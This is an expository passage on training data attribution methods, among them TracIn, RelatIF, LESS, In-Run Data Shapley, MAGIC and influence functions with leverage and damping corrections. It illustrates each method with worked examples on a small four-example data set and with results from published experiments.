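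None of these tests removes an example and retrains the model. The first only requires the scores to depend on the model, and the others check whether a person would find the chosen example plausible. But plausible examples aren't always influential. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, cite Koh and Liang's finding that the training images with the most influence on a prediction need not belong to the same class as the test image. If influence functions choose a picture of a dog to explain a prediction of "cat", the plausibility tests count this as a failure, even though the dog may really have had the largest effect.

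### RelatIF: influence per unit of disruption

Barshan and colleagues derived a kind of normalisation by asking which training example could change the query most if only that example's weight changed and the model's parameters could move no further than a fixed distance δ.

Their answer uses the first-order approximation behind influence functions. Changing the weight of example i by ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The limit on movement therefore limits ε to δ/‖H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ‖. The query changes by ε times the example's influence Iᵢ, apart from the sign, so the best example is the one with the largest value of

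|Iᵢ| / ‖H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ‖

The signed version of this score is called θ-RelatIF. An outlier that would move the parameters a long way gets a large denominator, so it ranks highly only if much of that movement affects the query. A second version, ℓ-RelatIF, limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters. It divides an example's influence on the query by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

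The two versions can disagree. In the small data set, θ-RelatIF ties A and C, as GradSim does, because moving either parameter a given distance has the same effect on the query. Under ℓ-RelatIF, C scores three times as high as A, which matches the ratio of their leave-one-out effects. Reweighting A moves its parameter a third as far as reweighting C does, but A's larger input offsets this, so the predictions on the training data change by the same amount. ℓ-RelatIF therefore divides both influences by the same number, which preserves their ratio.

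GradSim is RelatIF without the curvature. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show this by damping the Hessian, which means adding a constant to its diagonal before inverting it. When the constant is very large, the Hessian no longer matters, and θ-RelatIF ranks training examples in the same order as GradSim. GradSim can therefore be read as the change in the query per unit of parameter movement along the example's own gradient.

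RelatIF's choices were much more varied. For the 10,000 handwritten digits, its two versions chose 8,582 and 8,776 different training images. The model gave these images an average probability of about 0.93. For "Vasyukov", RelatIF chose Russian surnames with the same ending, such as Gasyukov and Haryukov.

Unlike Hanawa and colleagues, Barshan and colleagues also retrained their model. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the training image that a method ranked most helpful and trained the logistic regression again.

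| Method that chose the image | Change in the query's loss | Distance the parameters moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 |

The images chosen by RelatIF had about 80 per cent as much effect on the query as those chosen by influence functions, but moved the parameters only about a tenth as far. The difference in effect is within the margin of error, since the effect estimates have standard errors of 0.0023 to 0.0028. So for this simple model, normalisation reduced the effect on the query only slightly, if at all.

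### When a long gradient means a large effect

Gradient length carries information about influence. A model changes more when it trains on an example that it fits badly, and removing such an example can make a large difference. Suppose the targets of A and B were 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 2. The fitted weights would be the same, but the model would miss both targets by half as much. Removing A would then lower the query's prediction by 1/6 instead of 1/3. A's Grad-Dot score would also halve, from −3 to −1.5. Its GradSim score would stay at −0.707 however close the two targets came to the prediction, even as the effect of removing A shrank towards zero.

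Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Barshan and colleagues recommend RelatIF for explaining predictions to users, but accept that someone debugging a data set may want to see the outliers as well. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training examples by a measure of information loss that favours those with high variance, and notes that cosine similarity does the opposite.

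GradSim also doesn't follow from any expansion of ordinary training. A gradient step on one example changes the query's loss in proportion to Grad-Dot, without dividing by gradient length. Charpiat and colleagues' asymmetric similarity, which Bacha and George apply to loss gradients, divides Grad-Dot by the squared length of the example's gradient, whereas the cosine divides by that length only once.

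On the small data set, dividing by the squared length gives the leave-one-out effects exactly, but only because the model misses every target by 1. If the targets were 3.5 and 2.5, A's score would double to −2/3, even though the true effect would halve.

The closest thing to a derivation of GradSim is that a single step of fixed length on a single example changes the query's loss in proportion to it. Isonuma and Titov argue that Adam takes such a step. But an Adam step generally points in a different direction from the gradient, and it uses the gradient of a whole batch, so leaving out one example would not simply subtract that example's normalised gradient. Grad-Dot is therefore better justified as a prediction of the effect of a short period of further training, and it outperforms the cosine in the further-training tests covered later.

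The cosine can still agree better with retraining than the dot product does. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on four small sets of questions. One set matched a test set in task, one in answer format, one in both and one in neither. They then retrained the model without each set in turn, and repeated the experiment with a second collection of tasks. On average over four runs, the cosine (GradSim) ranked the four sets in the same order as retraining did in both experiments, while the dot product (Grad-Dot) did so in neither. In the second collection, Grad-Dot ranked the set most like the test questions third, although removing it did the most harm. The test is small, with only four items to rank each time, and it concerns sets of 256 examples, not single ones.

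Dividing by length also does not always stop the same examples from topping many lists. Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music-generating models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment against 480 generated pieces. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from differences between the segments' averages over all the pieces. Across the models, this share ranged from 10.6 to 40.3 per cent for Grad-Dot and from 10.6 to 40.1 per cent for the cosine. The gradients of the generated pieces partly shared a direction, and any segment whose gradient aligned with that direction scored highly for all of them. Segments with high averages did not have especially long gradients. Gradient lengths may also vary less here than in image classification, because each segment's loss averages over many tokens and there is no class label to get wrong.

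Han and colleagues also tested whether these high averages reflected real effects. They removed the 3,000 segments with the highest average Grad-Dot scores and fine-tuned each model again. In all four models, this lowered the log-likelihood of the generated pieces by between 0.0009 and 0.015 more per token than removing 3,000 random segments did. At least some of the segments that ranked highly for nearly every piece had therefore influenced the models' output in general.

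## Summing over training: TracIn and what it leaves out

Grad-Dot and GradSim use gradients from only the finished model, so they can miss an example's effect on the model earlier in training. TracIn avoids this by tracking the query's loss throughout training.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a piece of bookkeeping. Suppose that each training step uses a single example and that the query is the loss on a test input. Measure this loss before and after every step, and credit the difference to the example used in that step:

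Ideal TracIn(i) = Σ [q(θₜ) − q(θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that used example i

A positive score means that the steps on example i lowered the query's loss overall. Such an example is a "proponent" in their terms, and one with a negative score is an "opponent". Since every step belongs to exactly one example, the scores of all the examples add up to q(θ₀) − q(θ_T), the total fall in the query's loss over training. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to this total, and in the small data set from the first section they add up to zero.

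### From the ideal score to checkpoints

An analyst can compute the ideal score only by choosing the query before training begins or replaying the whole run. Pruthi and colleagues therefore make several approximations.

TracIn first replaces each fall in loss with its first-order estimate. A step on example i lowers the query's loss by about ηₜ∇q(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), which is the learning rate times Grad-Dot at the current parameters. The error is of the order of the learning rate squared. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the TracIn paper reports a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in the loss on 100 test images at each training step. The estimate is also reasonably accurate for the language model GPT2, for which *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports a relative error generally below 10 per cent.

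Real training steps use a batch of examples, with no obvious way to divide the actual fall in loss among them. The first-order estimate of that fall is easy to divide because the batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example in a batch of b gets 1/b times its own inner product.

Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, so the practical version uses whatever checkpoints they saved:

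TracIn(i) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇q(θₖ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ), summed over the checkpoints k

This formula assumes that the model trains on every example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also uses gradients from the next checkpoint, which may come thousands of steps after the model trained on the example. As a result, the scores add up only roughly to the fall in loss. An example that the model never trained on also gets a score, which Pruthi and colleagues suggest reading as the influence it would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

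The choice of checkpoints matters. For the digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version than scores from the last checkpoint. By the end, the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and advise against using those from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates.

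Finally, the formula assumes plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues accept that the derivation changes for other optimisers, but they expected the checkpoint formula to keep the same form. Ding and colleagues found errors when they applied the plain inner product to models trained with Adam, which suggests that this expectation was too optimistic.

### What the original experiments tested

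In their main experiments in 2020, Pruthi and colleagues tried to find mislabelled data. They changed the labels of 10 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability. They then trained a network on the corrupted data and ranked the images by self-influence, the TracIn score of an example when the query is its own loss. The first 20 per cent of the list contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. The first 20 per cent of the lists produced by influence functions and by another method, representer points, each contained less than half of them. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

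Self-influence is an easy case, though. When the training example and the query are the same, the inner product is the squared length of one gradient, so images are ranked by the length of their gradients at the chosen checkpoints. A mislabelled image has a long gradient until the network memorises the wrong label. The final network fitted 99.6 per cent of its training labels, so it makes sense that earlier checkpoints helped. But the experiment doesn't show whether TracIn ranks training examples correctly for a different query, and none of the paper's experiments checked individual scores by removing examples and retraining.

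On the photographs, weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate. Scores from the 30th checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from the 150th exposed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

To show that TracIn could handle a large data set, Pruthi and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, using three checkpoints and only the last layer. They first filtered out training images that the model misclassified, as they had in a test on text, because TracIn, like Grad-Dot, tends to put examples with long gradients at the top of many lists. Most of the proponents had the same label as the test image.

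### LESS: TracIn for choosing fine-tuning data

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to choose data for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow instructions. Given a handful of examples of a target task, they wanted to find the most useful 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples. Their score is

LESS(i) = Σₖ η̄ₖ cos(∇q(θₖ), Γᵢ(θₖ))

where k runs over four checkpoints, one per pass through the data, and η̄ₖ is the average learning rate during that pass. Using each step's own learning rate would favour examples that happened to come up early, when the rate was higher.

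Γᵢ is the update that Adam would make after seeing example i. LESS uses the example's gradient to update Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients, then divides the first average by the square root of the second, entry by entry. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the result as a preconditioned gradient. Γᵢ also includes the history of earlier steps, which is the same for every candidate, so only part of it comes from example i.

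Xia and colleagues use the cosine in LESS because they average the loss over the tokens of an answer, which gives short answers the largest gradients. When they used the inner product instead, LESS selected too many short answers and the resulting models did markedly worse. But a sum of cosines no longer approximates the fall in the query's loss, so the cosine version loses the property that motivated TracIn.

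Xia and colleagues make the method practical by compressing the gradients in two ways. They fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen original model. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the adapters have 135 million parameters, less than 2 per cent of the total. They then use a random projection to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Computing these features for all the candidates took 48 hours on a single A100 chip, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. The stored features can be reused for any number of target tasks.

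Using TracIn to choose training data is circular, because the checkpoints depend on data the analyst has not yet chosen. Xia and colleagues avoid this by taking their checkpoints from a short "warmup" run on a random 5 per cent of the data. Averaged over three benchmarks, models trained on data chosen with the warmup scored 49.3, compared with 46.2 when the gradients came from the original model and 46.0 when the data were chosen at random. Using one warmup checkpoint instead of four lowered the score to 47.8.

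The correction for Adam made less difference. When the warmup used the full data set, the Adam version averaged 50.5 and the plain gradient descent version 49.7, with the plain version slightly ahead on one of the three benchmarks. Repeated runs of LESS varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points on each benchmark, so an average gain of 0.8 points is weak evidence that the correction matters for choosing data.

### In-Run Data Shapley

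*Data Shapley in One Training Run* reaches the same sum starting from the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average of what they add to the groups they could join. In the usual version for training data, the players are examples and the winnings are the trained model's performance, so computing the value requires retraining on a huge number of subsets.

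In-Run Data Shapley instead treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and a subset's value is the change in the query's loss if the step used only that subset. To first order, each example contributes the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is that contribution, −ηₜ∇q(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ). Summing these values over training gives the step-by-step version of TracIn with the sign reversed, because TracIn counts a decrease in loss as positive. The game also gives a principled way to divide a batch's effect among its examples, which the ideal score lacks.

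A second-order version adds a term for interactions:

(ηₜ²/2) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · H_q Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ)

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and j runs over the batch. If a batch contains several similar examples that all lower the loss, this term is usually positive and reduces the credit that each of them gets. It reduced the approximation error on GPT2 to below 4 per cent. The term only covers examples in the same batch, however, and each game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached. Neither version follows what would have happened later if an example had been missing from an earlier step.

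With the ghost dot-product, the first-order version adds almost nothing to training time. The second-order version roughly doubles it. In one experiment, GPT2 was trained on about ten billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. Around 16 per cent of the passages had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those passages reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

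Scoring during training also shows when an example mattered. When the query was a mathematical text, general web pages helped in the first few iterations, then became harmful, and later had almost no effect. The proposed explanation is that such pages teach basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs first.

Computing the scores during training requires choosing the query before training begins. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that this approach can't be used when the validation data only become available afterwards. An analyst can save checkpoints and compute approximate scores later, but this brings back the errors of the checkpoint version.

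### The exact derivative through training

TracIn records what each step did to the query at the time. The leave-one-out effect depends on what is left of that change at the end of training. To see the difference, give each example j a weight αⱼ, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. With plain gradient descent, a training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σⱼ αⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θₜ)

with the sum taken over the batch. Changing αᵢ slightly has two effects on θₜ₊₁. If example i is in the batch, its own gradient pushes the parameters by a different amount. The step also starts from slightly different parameters, so all the gradients in the batch change. To first order, this second effect multiplies the existing displacement by (I − ηₜHₜ), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. Applying this rule at every step gives

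dθ_T/dαᵢ = − Σₜ ηₜ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

where t runs over the steps that used example i. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that, unlike influence functions, it doesn't require training to have converged.

The effect on the query follows by taking the inner product with the query's gradient at the end of training. Removing an example lowers its weight, so the sign changes, and the estimated effect of removal is

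Σₜ ηₜ ∇q(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

The step-by-step version of TracIn modifies this formula by replacing the product of matrices with the identity and using the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end of training.

The product accounts for everything training does after the visit, whereas TracIn assumes that the displacement caused by the visit stays the same. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. Positive curvature shrinks the displacement at modest learning rates, because training on the other examples moves the parameters back towards where they would have gone without the visit, while negative curvature makes the displacement grow.

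The four-example data set shows how large the error can be. Both weights start at 0, and each training step uses all four examples with a learning rate of 0.05. The query is again the prediction at (1, 1). The table gives the exact derivative with its sign reversed, to match the effect of removing an example.

| Example | TracIn after 100 steps | TracIn after 200 steps | Exact derivative | Leave-one-out effect |
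| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −15.5 | −30.5 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| B | +14.5 | +29.5 | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| C | −5.5 | −10.5 | −1/2 | −1 |
| D | +4.5 | +9.5 | +1/2 | +1 |

The TracIn scores add up correctly at both times. Their sum is −2, and the prediction has risen by 2. But the individual scores keep growing after the model has stopped changing. At the fitted weights, A still pulls w₁ up at every step and B pulls it down by the same amount, and TracIn counts every pull in full. But each later step removes 90 per cent of whatever displacement in w₁ remains, because the curvature there is 18 and 1 − 0.05 × 18 = 0.1. For w₂, a later step removes only 10 per cent, so the effects of C's pulls last longer than those of A's. The exact derivative puts C ahead of A by the correct factor of three, whereas TracIn, like Grad-Dot, puts A ahead.

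A network large enough to fit every example would not show this endless growth, because its per-example gradients would shrink towards zero. A learning rate that falls towards zero also limits the growth. In both cases, TracIn still doesn't account for what later training does to an early change.

The exact derivative is half the leave-one-out effect for all four examples. It is exact for a tiny reduction in an example's weight, but not necessarily for full removal. Removing A completely also removes half of the data that constrain w₁, so w₁ moves twice as far as the derivative predicts.

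### Restoring the product: SOURCE and MAGIC

Computing the product directly would require multiplying matrices with one row and one column per parameter, once for every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that requires less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as stationary within each.

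This assumption turns a long sum into a short formula. Suppose that an example contributes the same gradient at each of K steps, at learning rate η. In a direction with curvature h, what remains at the end of the segment is the gradient multiplied by

η [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + ⋯ ] = [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h

with K terms in the sum. If the direction is nearly flat, this is close to ηK, so every visit counts in full, as in TracIn. If the curvature is high enough for earlier changes to die out within the segment, the multiplier is close to 1/h, which is the correction that influence functions make. SOURCE then passes each segment's contribution through the later segments, which shrink or amplify it further. In the small data set, the multiplier for w₁ after 100 steps is 1/18, whereas TracIn in effect uses 5.

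SOURCE needs checkpoints from each segment and an estimate of the Hessian there. The 2024 paper estimates the Hessian with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation, so the result depends on how accurate that approximation is as well as on the number of segments. The paper reports the greatest advantage over other methods for models that have not converged or were trained in several stages.

*MAGIC* (2025) computes the derivative exactly, and avoids building the matrices by working backwards through the training run. For plain gradient descent, it starts with a vector equal to the query's gradient at the final parameters. At each step, it takes the inner product of the vector with the gradient of each example in that step's batch, multiplies by the learning rate, and adds the result to the example's score. It then multiplies the vector by (I − ηₜHₜ) and moves back a step. Multiplying a vector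 by the Hessian takes only a few times as much computation as computing a gradient.

One backward pass scores every training example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a pass takes about as much computation as the training run. But the running vector starts from the query, so each new query needs another pass. Scoring the 487 queries from the GPT2-small experiment described earlier would take as much computation as several hundred training runs. With TracIn, an analyst can compute the training gradients once per checkpoint and reuse them for every query.

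MAGIC also requires the exact run, so the analyst needs the training code, the initial parameters and the order of the data, and has to store or recompute the parameters at every step. Its scores describe what would happen if training started from the same parameters and used the examples in the same order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that this removes random variation between runs, so any change in the output comes from the data weights. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights lead to small, regular changes in the final model. *MathaMAGICal* finds that this depends on the training configuration. As with TracIn, the exact score is a sum over steps, so an analyst can see when an example had its effect.

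### Two copies of the same example

Suppose a model predicts w times its input, where w is its only parameter and starts at 0. The training set is two copies of an example with input 1 and target 1, and the query has the same input and target. Training raises w to 1, which reduces the query's loss from 0.5 to 0. If the model trains on the copies in turn with small steps, TracIn credits each copy with half of that reduction, or 0.25.

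Yet removing one copy and training to convergence has no effect on the query. Training on the other copy alone still brings w to 1, just more slowly. The exact derivative is also zero at convergence, because later steps erase any change to w and the query's gradient is zero once its loss is at its minimum.

The even split depends on small steps. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy used in training moves w to 1, so the ideal score gives that copy all 0.5 of the credit and the other copy none. The first-order estimate gives the first copy 1, twice the actual fall in loss. The interaction term in In-Run Data Shapley can correct this kind of overcounting. If a single step at learning rate 0.5 uses both copies, the first-order score gives each copy 0.5 and the second-order score gives each 0.25. The second-order scores add up to the right total, but they still split the credit between the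 copies instead of giving each zero.

Pruthi and colleagues use duplicates to argue that leave-one-out is the worse test of influence, because the model clearly learned something from the copies together. LESS also gives two identical examples equally high scores, as if choosing both would help twice as much, and Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation. They add that this kind of score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning".

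The value 0.25 is how much of the fall in loss occurred during the steps on this copy, so it is a sensible measure for dividing the credit for what the model learned. Someone deciding whether to delete the copy needs to know how much higher the final loss would be if it had been missing, which is zero.

Deleting either copy alone has no effect, but deleting both would be a mistake, because w would then stay at 0 and the loss at 0.5. The two TracIn scores add up to exactly the effect of deleting both, whereas the two leave-one-out effects add up to zero, as do the two exact derivatives.

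## Preconditioning: correcting the inner product for curvature

Grad-Dot and TracIn both rank A above C in the small data set because A's gradient is three times as long. Removing C nevertheless has three times the effect, because the training loss is much flatter in w₂ than in w₁. To account for this, an analyst can place a matrix M between the two gradients, so that steep directions count for less and flat directions for more:

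score(i) = ∇q(θ) · M∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The matrix M is called a preconditioner. If M is the identity matrix, the score is Grad-Dot. Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, and most methods for large models use an approximation to that inverse that takes less computation.

### Why the same push moves one parameter further than another

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Suppose a constant extra force of size g then acts on one parameter. As the parameter moves, the training loss pushes back with a force equal to the curvature h times the distance moved. The parameter stops where the two forces balance, at a distance of g/h from the minimum.

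In the small data set, the Hessian has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A push of 1 therefore moves w₁ by 1/18 and w₂ by 1/2. A's gradient is a push of 3 on w₁, which moves it by 3/18, or 1/6. C's gradient is a push of only 1 on w₂, but it moves w₂ by 1/2.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. A direction is steep when moving along it would quickly raise the loss on many examples, or on a few whose outputs are very sensitive to it. An example can move the model a long way in a direction that has little effect on the loss of the other examples.

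### Deriving the influence function

Let L be the sum of the training losses, and give example i a small extra weight ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise L + εℓᵢ, so the gradient is zero there:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term contributes the Hessian H times dθ/dε, and the second contributes ∇ℓᵢ(θ). Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

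dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Removing the example means changing its weight by −1. If the parameters keep moving at the same rate over that whole change, the effect on the query is

q(θ₋ᵢ) − q(θ) ≈ ∇q(θ) · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ)

This is the influence function, with its sign chosen to match removal. Koh and Liang use the average loss instead of the sum, so removal changes an example's weight by −1/n, but the factors of n cancel. In the small data set, the influence function gives the same scores as the exact derivative in the previous section, −1/6 for A and −1/2 for C. These scores are in the right order but half the true size.

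The derivation assumes, among other things, that training reached a minimum, since otherwise the gradients don't cancel. Wei and colleagues derive the term that is missing when training stopped early. It depends on the example's own curvature and on how far the parameters would still move if training continued on all the data. Most methods leave it out, on the grounds that it is small near a minimum.

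The Hessian must also be invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. A network with more parameters than examples usually has many directions in which the training loss is flat, and there the formula divides by zero. Where the curvature is negative, the formula gives a parameter change in the wrong direction.

The loss also needs a second derivative. Koh and Liang tested a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until an example is classified by a wide enough margin and is zero beyond that. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner where the two pieces meet, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner. Influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a tight curve in the influence calculation only, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

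Finally, the change in weight must be small, and removing an example completely is a large change when there are only four.

### Preconditioning can reverse a sign

Preconditioning can change the sign of a score as well as its size. In the small data set it changes only the size, because each gradient affects only one parameter. For example, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) to a linear model both have a large component along (1, 1), but they have opposite components along (1, −1). Their inner product is 8 − 2 = 6, where 8 comes from the shared component and −2 from the opposite ones. If the curvature is 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), the preconditioned product is 8/9 − 2, which is negative.

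Koh and Liang found many such reversals in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 counts as helpful for classifying a test 7, and every training 1 as harmful. Many of the training 7s count as harmful once the inverse Hessian is included.

### From one training step to many

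Grad-Dot measures the effect of upweighting a training example for a single step. The influence function measures the cumulative effect of the same upweighting over a long training run.

Near a minimum, each later training step multiplies an existing displacement by (I − ηH), as in the unrolled derivative of the previous section. If the example has slightly less weight at each of K steps, the total displacement per unit of weight is

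η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + ⋯ + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹]∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The first term alone gives Grad-Dot times the learning rate. The full sum is the one SOURCE uses within a segment, written for all directions at once. As long as η times the curvature is between 0 and 2 in every direction, the sum approaches H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ) as K grows, and this limit does not depend on the learning rate.

In the small data set, with a learning rate of 0.05, the effect on the query builds up as follows.

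| Number of steps | A | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.050 |
| 2 | −0.165 | −0.095 |
| 4 | −0.167 | −0.172 |
| 10 | −0.167 | −0.326 |
| 50 | −0.167 | −0.497 |
| Limit | −1/6 | −1/2 |

A's effect is nearly complete after two steps, while C's keeps growing and overtakes A's at the fourth. With complete removal, C's effect overtook A's only at the eighth step, because removing an example also reduces the curvature, which slows the approach to the limit.

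The *dattri* paper (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a library of attribution methods, describes TracIn as treating the Hessian as an identity matrix. This amounts to leaving out the shrinking between steps.

Koh and Liang also use this series to calculate the inverse. They first scale the loss so that the series converges. Then, starting from the query's gradient, they repeatedly multiply by (I − H) and add the query's gradient. Each repetition uses the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, and multiplying a vector by that Hessian takes about as long as computing a gradient. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they ran 5,000 repetitions ten times and averaged the results. This method, known as LiSSA, never has to store the Hessian. But it has to be rerun for every query, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence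 Functions* that it often takes thousands of repetitions to be accurate.

### Leverage and the missing factor of two

The influence function uses the curvature of the full data set, although removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. Without A, the curvature for w₁ falls from 18 to 9. A's push of 3 then moves w₁ by 3/9 = 1/3, which is exactly the true effect.

Using the curvature of the remaining data in this way is called a Newton step:

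∇q(θ) · H₋ᵢ⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where H₋ᵢ is the Hessian without example i. The step goes straight to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the remaining loss, so it is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the small data set. Its disadvantage is that every removal needs a new inverse. In the experiments of *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), its error was usually very small even where the error of the influence function was large.

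For linear models there is a shortcut. Define the leverage of example i as

leverageᵢ = cᵢ xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input and cᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. For the squared loss cᵢ is 1, and for logistic regression it is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Dividing the influence function by one minus the leverage gives the Newton step exactly.

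| Example | Grad-Dot | Influence function | Leverage | Influence ÷ (1 − leverage) | Leave-one-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | +3 | +1/6 | 1/2 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| C | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1/2 | 1/2 | +1 | +1 |

Without regularisation, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, or 2/4 here. With a hundred examples per parameter, the average would be 0.01 and the correction would hardly matter.

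In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the correction on five two-class problems with images, text and sound. They trained logistic regression on features from existing models or on word counts, removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples, and retrained. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they added up the corrected scores of its members. These estimates were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while those from plain influence functions were usually too small.

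The error depended on the amount of data per parameter. On a set of film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered features, and plain influence functions got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins discarded data. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, plain influence functions were accurate only under strong regularisation. Regularisation adds curvature that remains when any example is removed, so it lowers every example's leverage.

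A size error doesn't affect the ranking if all the examples have similar leverage. But if two examples have the same influence score and leverages of 0.1 and 0.9, the Newton step for the second is nine times as large. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, plain influence functions underestimated the effect of removing some groups more than others, depending on how the groups were chosen, and misranked the groups. Outliers are especially likely to have high leverage. In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test picture to the training data, and plain influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing it would change the prediction for that picture. Someone searching for bad data could therefore miss the examples that affect predictions most.

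Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how the errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed features. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of features and k the number of examples removed at random, with k and d both well below √n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Newton step's error in the parameters is kd/n², and the gap between it and the influence function is

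(k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2)) / n²

Removing the k examples moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Relative to this shift, the gap is about (k + d)/n for the influence function, and the error is about √(kd)/n for the Newton step. The d/n part of the gap is the average leverage, and the k/n part, the fraction of the data removed, appears because deleting a tenth of the examples also removes about a tenth of the curvature. Both parts are small for a single example in a data set with many examples per feature.

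Correcting for leverage deals with the first part. For the second, Rubinstein and Hopkins propose also multiplying by n/(n − k), which brings the accuracy for random groups close to that of the Newton step. This factor assumes that the removed examples share their directions with the rest of the data. In the small data set, A and C constrain different parameters, so their leverage-corrected scores already add up to the true effect of removing both, −4/3. Multiplying by the factor would double this correct estimate.

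These results are for logistic regression. In a neural network, the Hessian is usually only roughly approximated, which adds a source of error besides leverage.

### Damping, and the way back to Grad-Dot

Most practical methods add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. This damping ensures that the inverse exists even when some directions are flat, and it cancels negative curvature if λ is large enough. The damping corresponds to the penalty on movement that Wei and colleagues used to derive Grad-Dot.

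Damping replaces the factor 1/h in each direction with 1/(h + λ). This makes little difference where the curvature h is much larger than λ, but where h is much smaller, the factor is close to 1/λ whatever the curvature, so the correction disappears. In the small data set, A's score becomes −3/(18 + λ) and C's becomes −1/(2 + λ).

| Damping | A | C | C's score ÷ A's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
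| 0 | −0.167 | −0.500 | 3.0 |
| 1 | −0.158 | −0.333 | 2.1 |
| 6 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 1.0 |
| 100 | −0.025 | −0.010 | 0.39 |
| Very large | −3/λ | −1/λ | 0.33 |

At a damping of 6 the two examples tie. Above that, A ranks first again, and with very large damping the scores approach Grad-Dot divided by λ. Grad-Dot and the influence function are two ends of one family of scores, so a paper that reports "influence functions" with heavy damping may in effect be reporting Grad-Dot.

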